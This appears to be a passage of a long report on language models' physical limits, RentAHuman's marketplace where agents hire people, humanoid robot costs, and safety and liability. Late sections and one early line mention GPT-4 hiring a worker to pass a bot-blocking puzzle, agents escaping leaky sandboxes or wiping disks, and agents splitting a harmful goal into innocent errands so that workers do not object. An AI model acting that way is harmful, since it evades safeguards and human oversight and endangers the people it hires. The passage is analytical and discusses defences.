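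In another new test, models did worse when they had to control a robot's body. Robots' Last Exam, first published on 28 November, simulates whole jobs in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. In one version, models control free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 jobs, Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. In the other version, the grippers belong to a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its arm movements. None of the nine models completed any job in that version, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

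The models had to understand the same jobs in both versions, so the body explains the difference in results. With a body, they must work out, for example, whether an elbow will hit the counter when the hand reaches for a cup. But even with floating grippers, the best model failed 11 jobs. Fable 5.2 did better on short tasks with the starting position prepared, completing 46 of 80. LeCun's worry about compounding errors seems justified here, because an early mistake can make the later steps impossible.

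### Slow responses

Across these tests, the models respond slowly, lose track of positions, and are bad at grasping. These weaknesses need different solutions.

Slow responses are the easiest of these problems to measure. In tests by Berman and colleagues, a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without written reasoning. With a lot of reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn. Faster models will help, and engineers can also design the robot to need fewer replies.

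Robocurve showed how much this can achieve with real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. In the original setup, Astra often had to wait for another of its own replies before the arms could continue. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's Codex, that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands together. The model stayed the same, and so did the number of calls it could make. Laurente-Ticong reports these results:

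| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Anyone who tested only the first setup would have concluded that Astra fails at this task half the time and is very expensive. Time and cost then dropped considerably, though four minutes and $12.72 is still a lot for three bottles. Ten attempts per setup is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

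A robot can also carry out a task without calling a language model along the way. An earlier system, in which a model corrected its own code during the task, called the model as many as 66 times per attempt. In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, models develop the control code in advance and the robot then runs it unchanged, which succeeded 70.0% of the time. The drawback is that no model can rewrite the code if something unexpected happens during the task.

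*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a slow general model gives directions and a small, fast policy on the robot carries them out. The small policy could also keep working if the internet connection failed, which matters for a robot carrying a pan of hot water.

### A map for a robot

HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, aims to improve memory for places. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a capable language model still needs a vision-language-action model (VLA) between it and the robot's basic skills. They connected Astra to a real Unitree G1 with a library of skills for walking to a place, picking up and putting down objects, and opening a drawer.

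The robot first explores the room. Astra chooses where it should look, and the system stores camera pictures, laser measurements and the robot's positions. Astra builds a digital copy of the room in a simulator from this data. During a task, it can consult this copy for things out of sight, choose a skill and a target, and try something else if the skill reports a failure.

The robot worked in a kitchen it had never seen, without a policy trained for that kitchen. It gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away spoiled cartons. When someone asked for their medicine, it used its stored pictures to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over.

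This is almost the coffee test, and it shows that an external map can make up for a weakness that caused every model to fail in Anthropic's office. But Huh and colleagues rely mainly on demonstrations and give no success rate for these tasks, so it could fail often. The engineers also had to provide the skills. Astra worked out that it should open a drawer, while the drawer skill lined the hand up with the handle, hooked it and walked the robot backwards. SayCan divided the work in a similar way in 2022, though Astra has far better information about what is in the room.

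### Touch and grasping

Lack of touch is sometimes clearly the problem. Spinelli and Martins' robot failed only one touch mission, in which it got stuck against a table leg. It had no sensor to detect this, whereas a person would have felt the leg at once.

The explanation is less clear for grasping. The models that moved the arm in "Claude plays robotics" received force-sensor readings but still almost always failed, and the biggest improvement came from a visual cursor. Robots can also do delicate work without much sense of touch. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of 15 household challenges within months, although the roboticist who set them had expected them to take years. Its robots, which had no force sensing, spread peanut butter and put a key in a lock.

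Those robots were trained on recorded movements, whereas Astra had to work out each grasp. This suggests that the general models lack skill as much as sensation. They may contain the information that a towel is soft and belongs in the washing machine, but no reliable movements for picking it up by an edge. A pretrained grasping policy might supply those movements, as MolmoAct did for the arm, but better touch sensors alone wouldn't.

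Robots in general, not just those controlled by language models, are better at getting to a place than at handling things there. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the field and found that autonomous navigation is already in commercial use, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the lab. General models can already do much of the deciding and some of the moving, so the missing part of many household jobs is now competent handling of objects.

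## Software that hires people, 2005 to 2026

People already handle objects well, and software has been able to hire them since 2005, when Amazon launched Mechanical Turk. Companies used the website to pay people for small tasks that computers did badly, such as tagging images, transcribing recordings and answering surveys. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that the site once connected more than 500,000 workers with such tasks. They earned a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "artificial artificial intelligence".

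Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "human intelligence through an API". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that lets one program use another. If a photo-sorting program couldn't tell whether a picture showed a cat, it could send the picture to Mechanical Turk, wait for a person to answer and continue.

In a conventional program that hires people, a programmer has decided in advance when to request help and what to request. An agent built on a language model can work out during a task that it needs a person, write the instructions and judge the result. In a 2023 test, for instance, GPT-4 sought a hired worker's help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

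Mechanical Turk's typical tasks needed only a screen, so AI could learn to do them too. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the workers were already using AI for their tasks. Amazon permanently closed the service on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). By then, another website was offering software human help with tasks that require a body.

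### How an agent hires someone

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that RentAHuman took a day and a half to build. Liteplo had several AI agents write and revise the code until it worked, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*.

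A developer connects an agent to the site through its API or through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way of giving models access to other software. Hiring then works like this:

1. People who want work create profiles with their location, skills and hourly rate. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* adds that in the early days they also had to give the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, so that they could receive payment.
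2. The agent searches the profiles by place, skill and price. If one person looks right, it can message them directly. Otherwise it posts a bounty, a public listing that offers payment for a task. The bounty describes the job, the pay for each worker, the number of workers wanted and often the proof they must send.
3. People apply, and the agent chooses among them.
4. The client puts the money into escrow, which means that it is set aside until the job is done. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists two ways to pay, by card or in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.
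5. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo with a record of the time or place.
6. The agent compares the proof with the instructions and releases the money.

Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* reports that clients pay an 18% fee on top of the worker's pay. It also points out that every agent acts for a person or company. Under the site's terms, this client is responsible for what the agent does and must pay anyone it hires.

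One of the first listings was for collecting a registered package from a downtown post office, The Decoder reported in February. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes what is probably the same job, in San Francisco, for $40. If everything had gone to plan, the agent would have picked an applicant who lived nearby, and the client would have put the $40 into escrow. The worker would have collected the package and photographed the label. The agent would then have checked the tracking number in the photo and released the money.

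Thirty people applied for a $40 job picking up a package in San Francisco, but after two days it was still at the post office. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) also mentions that nobody had completed the job for days. The reason is unclear. The agent may never have chosen anyone, or the clerk may have wanted proof that a stranger was allowed to take a registered package. In either case, there were enough applicants. The job needed somebody to make a decision or sign a form, which software or its owner could have done without a body.

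### Who posted the jobs in February

Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), conducted the first systematic study of the site. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, they downloaded all 303 bounties that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026.

At that moment the site's homepage displayed 12,049 bounties. According to the researchers, the homepage was counting places for workers. A listing for 500 people to follow a social media account offers 500 places, and the 303 listings together offered exactly 12,049. Other reports probably repeated the same kind of count. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, and Becher reported 11,300 active bounties in March. A reader who assumed that each bounty was a separate job would have thought the site had about 40 times as many jobs as it did.

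The identifier attached to each bounty shows how it reached the site:

| How the bounty was posted | Bounties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% |

Mehta and Deshkumar call the API and MCP "programmatic" channels, which together account for 32.7% of the bounties. A programmatic post need not come from an autonomous agent, so this is not necessarily the share of jobs that AI agents created. Suppose the owner of 50 shops wants a photo of every window display. She could write a ten-line script that posts 50 bounties through the API, with no AI involved, or tell a chatbot to post them through MCP and approve each one herself. Either way, the bounties would count as programmatic, although a person decided to hire.

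The count can also miss agents, because one that operates an ordinary web browser would appear among the website's users. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore describe 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting. The share of jobs that an agent decided on could be much smaller.

They also found other good signs of automation. One MCP account, which used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address beginning with 127.0.0.1. Every computer uses that address for itself, so a worker who followed the link would have reached their own machine. This strongly suggests that software generated the listing and that nobody checked it. But the shop owner's script could also post every 28 seconds and contain a bad link.

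A few listings read as if an agent had written them for its own purposes. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and holes for cameras, and included the sentence "I need a body." It drew 31 applications. Another asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that people were behind the accounts, and people sometimes pose as robots for fun.

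The share of new bounties posted programmatically also fell after the launch, from about 39% in the first five days to 24.3% from 10 February onwards. That would fit a burst of developers trying out something new.

Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings that sought help with fraud, impersonation and other kinds of abuse.

### Many applicants, few hires

The median pay in the February sample was $25 per worker, and over a third of the bounties offered less than $10. Qazinform found that many people were asking for around $50 an hour, but they applied despite the low pay. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications, although their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Even the lower total averages nearly 100 applications per bounty, but a few listings attracted thousands, and the median was 29.

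Very few applicants got a job. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places. Of the 303 bounties, 37 were marked "completed", but only two of those had a worker on record.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients get work done for free. To see how this could happen, one of them applied for a bounty that paid people to follow an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot with the application. Nobody accepted the application or paid. The client had gained a follower without owing anything, and escrow didn't help because clients don't put money into it for workers they haven't hired.

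One test shows that the trick is possible, but not that it explains the other 35 listings. A client can close a bounty by hand, so some of the 35 may have been trial posts or jobs given to someone outside the site. The record does show that "completed" was a nearly useless label. Mechanical Turk had a better rule, which automatically approved finished work if the client neither approved nor rejected it within 30 days.

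### What the listings asked for in May

Three months later, Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected a larger sample for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). Of the 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, 531 were already cancelled. A cancelled listing isn't a completed job, but it isn't necessarily a failure, since the client may have changed their mind.

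About a fifth of the 981 didn't offer work. They were advertisements, or people offering their own services. That left 779 real tasks. Two people independently read every listing and recorded what it required, and a third settled their disagreements. A listing could require several things at once:

| Requirement | Listings (of 779) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 450 | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
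| Photo | 289 | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 241 | 30.9% |
| Video | 207 | 26.6% |
| Proof of location | 83 | 10.7% |

About half of the tasks on a site that promised "physical labor for AI" could be done at a desk. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had found that 91.7% of bounties allowed remote work. The two figures measure different things, since a task can be both physical and remote, such as photographing one's own street for a client in another country.

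YeckehZaare also recorded how the site labelled each client. Of the 779 listings, 676 were labelled "human", 72 (9%) had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labelled "other". Comparing this 9% with February's 32.7% can't show a decline, because in February the site labelled 300 of 303 clients as human, including every one that had posted through the API or MCP. The labels come from the users or the site, and outsiders can't check them.

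The 72 listings also came from only 20 displayed names. Half of the listings are under one name, and 13 more under that name are labeled "human". Perhaps somebody switched between posting by hand and using an agent, or perhaps nobody took the label seriously.

Three quarters of the agent-labelled listings required physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labelled ones, as we would expect if agents were hiring people to do things they can't do themselves. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, and the listings were posted under so few names that one or two clients could have produced the whole difference. YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test with new data.

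RentAHuman had almost no competition. YeckehZaare searched two similar sites and found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. If many agents had been looking for people to hire, some would probably have tried these sites too.

### Trying to earn money there

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, signed up in February and offered to work for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and never got an answer.

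An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours, and an email. After two days he had not made "a single cent", according to the headline of his article, which Ars Technica republished as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

Rogers might have earned $110 if he had delivered the flowers, so his result doesn't prove that nobody could get paid. Becher relays his more damaging observation that the founders of AI startups closely managed the supposedly autonomous agents and used them for publicity. Adi seems to have handled the messages without much restraint, but it is unclear whether sending flowers to Anthropic was its idea.

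Many of the other early jobs were also meant to generate publicity. The best-known one offered up to $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it. According to Gadget Review, this was a contest, and only three of the people who held signs were paid. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding signs in public became the typical job on the site, and that its front page featured a man who had done so at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. A job like this requires a body, but it mainly advertises the idea of AI hiring people.

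Gadget Review found one verified payment at the time. It went to Pierre Vannier, the head of an AI startup, for checking the access keys stored in some software files, which he could do at his desk.

### Profiles and paid work

Registrations grew much faster than the evidence of work. Soon after the launch, the site's own counters showed 164,457 people for hire and 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express. Teletica reported that about 392,000 people had registered by 11 February, but that only a fraction of users had connected the wallet they needed to receive money, so many had probably signed up out of curiosity. The count was near 600,000 in March and above 800,000 by September.

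In early December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed over 787,000 profiles from more than 100 countries. That is slightly fewer than in September, perhaps because the company had removed some. Profiles are free to create, and the total doesn't show how many of their owners have ever worked through the site or still use it.

The company has published much less about completed jobs. Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. With about 590,000 people registered, that would be less than one job for every hundred profiles. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the public listings, where only two completed listings had a worker on record in February. It could still be accurate, since the public listings may leave out direct bookings and older bounties. If the company counts each worker's place as a job, a few campaigns with 500 places each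 could also account for much of the total.

Revenue isn't clear evidence of work either. In *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed the company, Liteplo reports recurring revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks. Becher mentions that clients paid no subscription, but workers could pay $9.99 a month to verify their accounts. About 2,000 of these subscriptions would bring in $20,000 a month, so a good part of the early income may have come from people hoping for work rather than from clients.

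The business also changed during the year, and by December its homepage was aimed at ordinary customers as much as agents. The company invited them to put a sign on a busy corner, compare two designs, test an app or "collect human data on autopilot". It lists recordings of household chores for robot training among the jobs it has handled, so it now competes with the firms that pay people to film themselves cleaning. Clubic notes that the terms also allow uploaded material to be used to train AI models. None of this requires an agent to do the hiring, since a customer such as a robotics company can order the videos itself.

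Some jobs were completed and paid for. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two from the autumn. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," and someone in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it.

The sign in Budapest was misleading, because the client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site. The Porto listing gave no purpose, so either an agent or a person might have thought of it. Liteplo, the founder of this marketplace for AI agents, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

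A job is agent-initiated only if it begins with the agent concluding that it needs a person. The company says it has tried something like this with an AI-managed laundromat, to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from mistakes. This is a harder test than holding a sign, because clothes have to come out clean every day. But the company's description includes no results and doesn't make clear how much its staff stepped in.

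In the best case so far, an agent helping to run a convention found that beer was running low and paid a person to bring more, according to Semafor, which relays WIRED's reporting. If that account is right, the agent identified a physical problem and hired someone to solve it as part of a larger task that people had given it. One delivery shows that this can happen, but only RentAHuman's internal records could show how often it does, because the public listings don't reveal who got paid or who decided to hire.

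## Whether hired people can stand in for robots

Whoever brought the beer to the convention had to lift it, keep their balance and get it through a door. A language model controlling a robot would struggle with all three. A hired person already has balance, touch and fast reactions, so the model only has to write "bring two crates of beer to the back door".

For most practical purposes, then, hiring people answers claim 1, that language models cannot act physically. A manager can get a warehouse emptied without lifting anything, and a model can likewise get physical work done by hiring someone, even though only the worker acts physically.

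Hiring people does little to address claim 2, that language models do not understand physical things, and it can even hide the problem. In an interview covered by 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, Yann LeCun gave the example of a car wash 100 metres away. When someone asks whether to walk there, many language models recommend walking because it is close, and overlook that the car has to come too. If such a model hired someone to get a car washed and told them to walk, the worker would take the car anyway, and the model would receive a photo of a clean car. Workers fix bad instructions without mentioning it, so a model's success with hired people is poor evidence that it understands the task.

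The model also learns very little from the errand, which matters for claim 3, that advanced AI needs embodied learning. It usually gets back a message, a photo or a short video. Only 19.4% of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions, so most clients probably get one report per job. The model gets no data on how heavy the crates were or how close the worker came to dropping one, and its weights don't change.

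Hiring people would still let a model experiment, much as a learner with a body can try something unusual and see what happens. The model could ask someone to press the coffee machine's button with no cup in place and film the result. But at RentAHuman's median pay of $25, a thousand such experiments would cost $25,000, and a model learning to pour would need many more.

The bigger exception is paying people to record themselves. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, lists filming an ordinary hour of one's own life among the tasks on RentAHuman. A developer who trains a model on enough of these films can change what it has learned, as Figure did with Helix 2.5, although the model still learns only from other people's actions. Hired people may well be more useful as a source of data for robots than as a replacement for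 them.

### What a robot costs per hour

Whether a person or a robot is cheaper depends on four things: the robot's price, its upkeep, how many hours it runs, and how much it gets done in an hour compared with a person. The cost of one human-equivalent hour is

(purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ (hours run per year × productivity relative to a person).

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries bins around warehouses. It disclosed its prices in September 2026 because it was preparing to go public. A customer pays about $200,000 for the newest version, $20,000 for deployment, and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility assumes that the robot lasts five years, so with deployment included, it costs about $220,000 ÷ 5 + $36,000 = $80,000 a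 year.

The human wage in this comparison is $25 an hour, close to what an American warehouse worker costs an employer. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's filing, puts that cost at $24 to $28 an hour with taxes and benefits.

| Hours run per year | Cost at 10% productivity | At 25% | At 100% | Productivity needed to match $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $400 | $160 | $40 | 160% |
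| 4,000 (two shifts) | $200 | $80 | $20 | 80% |
| 6,240 (120 hours a week) | $128 | $51 | $13 | 51% |

On a single shift, Digit costs more than a person even if it works as fast. Sankar reaches a similar result for customers who rent the robot at $8,500 a month. They pay about $49 an hour if it works one shift a day, and match the cost of a person only if it works roughly two.

Few companies publish how productive their humanoids are. The brand manager of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). If Digit were equally productive, it would cost between $26 and $43 per human-equivalent hour when running 120 hours a week, and at best would about break even. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work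 half as fast as humans*, gives a target of 80% for 2027. At that rate, two ordinary shifts would be enough to break even.

Agility's own comparison is much more favourable to the robot. Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع* reports that the company compares $400,000 for a Digit over five years with $1.1 million for people, and expects the customer to save about $670,000. This estimate counts the entire cost of the human shifts as saved, so it assumes that one robot fully replaces them. It also assumes 120 hours of work a week, whereas Figure's robot at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours in ten months, or 29 hours a week. At 29 hours a week, a Digit would cost over $50 an hour even if it worked as fast as a person.

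The formula also leaves out some costs. If someone has to watch the robot the whole time, as in Tau's home cleanings, that person's wage alone uses up the $25. If a general language model controls the robot, the model's replies would cost around $190 an hour at the rate Robocurve paid after improving its controls.

Cheaper robots change the result only for jobs the robots can do. Banyan Hill's *Here's What's Holding the $38B Robot Boom Back* (2026) mentions a small humanoid, the Unitree R1, that sells from $4,900. If it lasted five years without any upkeep, working one shift a day at 10% of a person's productivity, it would cost less than $5 for each hour of human work it replaced. But humanoids still have trouble with jobs as simple as picking up a loose cable, and when a robot can't do a job, its productivity is zero at any price.

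For occasional errands, hiring a person is cheaper than buying a robot, almost regardless of how good robots get. If an agent needs an hour of physical work every weekday, a Digit bought for the job would run 260 hours a year and cost about $308 an hour, even if it were as productive as a person. A worker at $25 an hour would cost $29.50 with RentAHuman's fee, and the agent would pay only when it hired someone.

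### Beyond the price

People do most physical tasks much faster than robots. Robocurve's arms needed four minutes to stand up three bottles, which takes a person a few seconds. But hiring someone can be slow, as it was for the owner of the package at the San Francisco post office, while a robot already in the room can start at once.

Robots are already reliable at repetitive work. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AGIBOT's G2 worked for 140 hours without a break on an electronics production line and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates that Figure's robot at BMW loaded just under 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The robot did nothing else during the pilot, while the people nearby switched between tasks and dealt with whatever went wrong. Humanoids slow down or stop when a part has a different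 shape or position.

LeCun went further, telling his interviewer that vision-language-action models have basically failed, partly because each new task needs its own demonstrations. His verdict seems too harsh, since Liber-0 completed 36% of its random tasks without any demonstrations, but failing the other 64% makes it too unreliable to run errands.

This matters because most of the jobs an agent would hire someone to do are of the second kind. Post offices differ in their counters, their clerks and what they accept as identification. A person can also send back information the model didn't ask for, such as that the shop has closed and there is another one across the road.

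Dangerous work is the best case for using a robot even when it costs more. In *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026), Agility's chief executive describes Digit's work as repetitive, dirty and likely to injure the people who do it. Robots can also be dangerous, and earlier industrial machines were usually so large and fast that factories had to fence them off. But it is worse for a model to send a stranger into a place it can't see. A model that doesn't understand that a wet loading ramp is slippery is unlikely to warn the worker.

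Robots also make it easier for the model to check the result. A robot's cameras and joint sensors send data throughout the task, so the model can detect halfway through that the robot has the wrong box. With a hired person, the model usually sees only evidence of the end result, and a photo may be old, taken somewhere else or made with an image generator. Asking for more evidence burdens the worker. YeckehZaare scored listings from 0 to 5 by how much they required workers to reveal or document, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. A client who wants proof as complete as a robot's logs would have to film the worker for the whole job.

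### AI as a foreman

Robots are also scarce. Agility plans to have about 7,000 of its newest Digit robots in use by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035, while RentAHuman signed up hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. Some researchers therefore expect AI to transform physical work by directing people before it does so through robots.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a time when AI can do most mental work but robots can't yet do most manual work. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones. AI would watch what they do, advise each of them in real time, improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many people on complicated projects. None of this would have to wait for better robots.

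They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, and get there by multiplying three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Studies of output within a single firm suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI might bring most people close to that level, or beyond it.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** The most productive firms produce roughly three times as much as the average firm from the same resources, and AI could copy their planning and organisation.
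- **More workers, about 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over would move to manual work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain how large the gains would be.

The factors probably overlap. A firm may be among the most productive partly because it employs the best workers, in which case multiplying 2 by 3 counts those workers twice. Equipment also limits output. A bakery with one oven doesn't bake twice as much bread with twice as many bakers. Davidson and Hadshar chose a smaller improvement for the second factor because AI can't quickly replace a firm's machines, but the third factor still depends on the new manual workers having equipment to use.

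The first factor also treats skill as mostly knowing what to do, which is only partly true. A new warehouse worker wastes time looking for things, and a voice in their ear could tell them where to go. But the best plasterer in a firm has a feel for the work that comes from years of plastering. Brooks's argument about touch applies here too, because an AI with only video can't tell an apprentice how hard to press.

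It is also unclear whether people would put up with it. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the change could reduce people's freedom, and that its speed depends on regulation and how well people adapt. Many workers would hate having a camera and a microphone on them all day. A firm could pay them more to accept it, but that would use up some of the gain.

There is little direct evidence so far. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, the team with Claude took about half as long as the other team. That matches the first factor, but most of the work was software. RentAHuman's jobs are mainly separate small errands, and nobody has shown an AI running a building site this way. The estimate is best read as an upper range for what much stronger AI could do with willing workers and enough equipment. Only one of the three factors needs to be right for physical output to double without new robots,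 which would be an enormous change.

If it happened, it would also affect when robots become worthwhile. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for manual work might rise, although an influx of former office workers could hold them down. At a wage of $50 an hour, a Digit on two shifts would break even at 40% productivity instead of 80%, so a shortage of manual workers would make robots worthwhile sooner.

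### Does the lack of a body make a model safe?

If a language model needs a robot or a willing person to move anything, perhaps it can't do much harm. LeCun made a related argument in 2026, but about models' understanding rather than their lack of bodies. He was speaking at Sciences Po in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a slower race to build the most advanced models in case people lose control of them. According to Alliancy, LeCun thinks only an AI more intelligent than people could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that language models are far from this because they don't understand the physical world. He expects such an AI to exist eventually, but not within three years. Two weeks later, Fortune published an interview with him headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

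In the interview that 鉅亨網 covered, LeCun called language models inherently unsafe because nobody can guarantee what they will do as agents, and he mentioned coding agents that had wiped a disk by mistake. In his lecture at Brown University, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". These positions are compatible if he expects accidents but no catastrophe.

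His argument also depends on the assumption that a model that is bad at physical tasks must be too weak to do great harm in other ways. The results of 2026 count against this. GPT-6.2 Astra can't load a washing machine, yet its predecessor nearly solved a set of research-level mathematics problems. An agent with no physical skills could still delay surgery by shutting down a hospital's computers.

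*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun also blames recent cases of AI agents going rogue on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Better sandboxes would help, but a leak explains only how an agent got out. Developers also deliberately connect many agents to the internet because that makes them more useful. Alliancy's reporter adds that, by LeCun's own reasoning, the systems to worry about would be the world models he wants to build.

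A model without a body can still affect the physical world through networks, existing machines and people. Berman and colleagues point out that it is already plausible for a language model to control a fixed robot arm in laboratories and light manufacturing, so even modest improvements in handling objects matter for safety.

People are the most flexible of these channels. Someone who wants help with a crime has usually had to recruit accomplices through slow, risky contacts. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a marketplace with an API makes this much easier, because workers see the task but not its purpose. JURIST describes how an agent could divide one harmful goal into many ordinary-looking errands, so that no worker sees enough to object. Mehta and Deshkumar found clear evidence of people misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their owners wanted.

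The usual reply is that people, unlike robots, can refuse, notice that something is wrong and report it. When a job has many applicants, reporting protects much more than refusal does, provided that someone reads the reports and acts on them. Suppose that a suspicious-looking job attracts 29 applicants, the median in February, who decide independently. If each has a 90% chance of backing out, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the client has about a 95% chance of finding somebody. If each has only a 5% chance of reporting the job, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%.

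Neither helps if the task looks innocent, so the platform matters more than any single worker, because only the platform can see all the listings from one account. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 February listings. The rules flagged 52, with one false positive, and they say the site had no such defences at the time. An agent could spread its errands over several accounts or sites, so rules like these would catch careless abuse more easily than carefully planned abuse.

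A stronger version of the argument from bodies is that, as long as people do nearly all the physical work, an AI that turned against them would soon have nobody to repair its power stations or build its chips. Davidson and Hadshar think that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, and that faster growth in robotics would therefore bring the danger closer. So the shortage of capable robots limits the worst outcomes for now, but it limits fraud, stalking and sabotage much less, because a few hired people are enough to carry those out.

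### Who is responsible

An AI agent can't be legally responsible for the people it hires. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. It cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because an AI agent has no intentions, the person or company it acts for is responsible. *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*, published by the Lyon Firm, which represents people suing over harm caused by AI agents, adds that under a California law in effect since 2026, organisations can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

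It is less clear who should legally count as the other party to a worker's contract when several people or companies are involved. JURIST names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. RentAHuman's terms name the client, but a court might not treat those terms as decisive, particularly if the agent's software caused the problem.

An American case about hiring software may help to settle how far a software company's responsibility goes. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that he sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that Workday had acted as their agent under anti-discrimination law. In July 2024 a California court let the case go ahead, without ruling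 on whether Workday is liable. If that argument succeeds, companies whose software chooses among applicants for errands might face similar claims, although the workers may first have to show that they legally count as employees.

That question is open too. In *AI is hiring* (2026), Mixon, an attorney at the California Court of Appeal, asks who the employer is if an agent sends a worker to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. Courts disagree even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they are workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled them so closely, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that an agent's very precise instructions make an employment relationship more likely. But someone who freely applies for a single $25 errand and never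 hears from the client again looks much more like a contractor.

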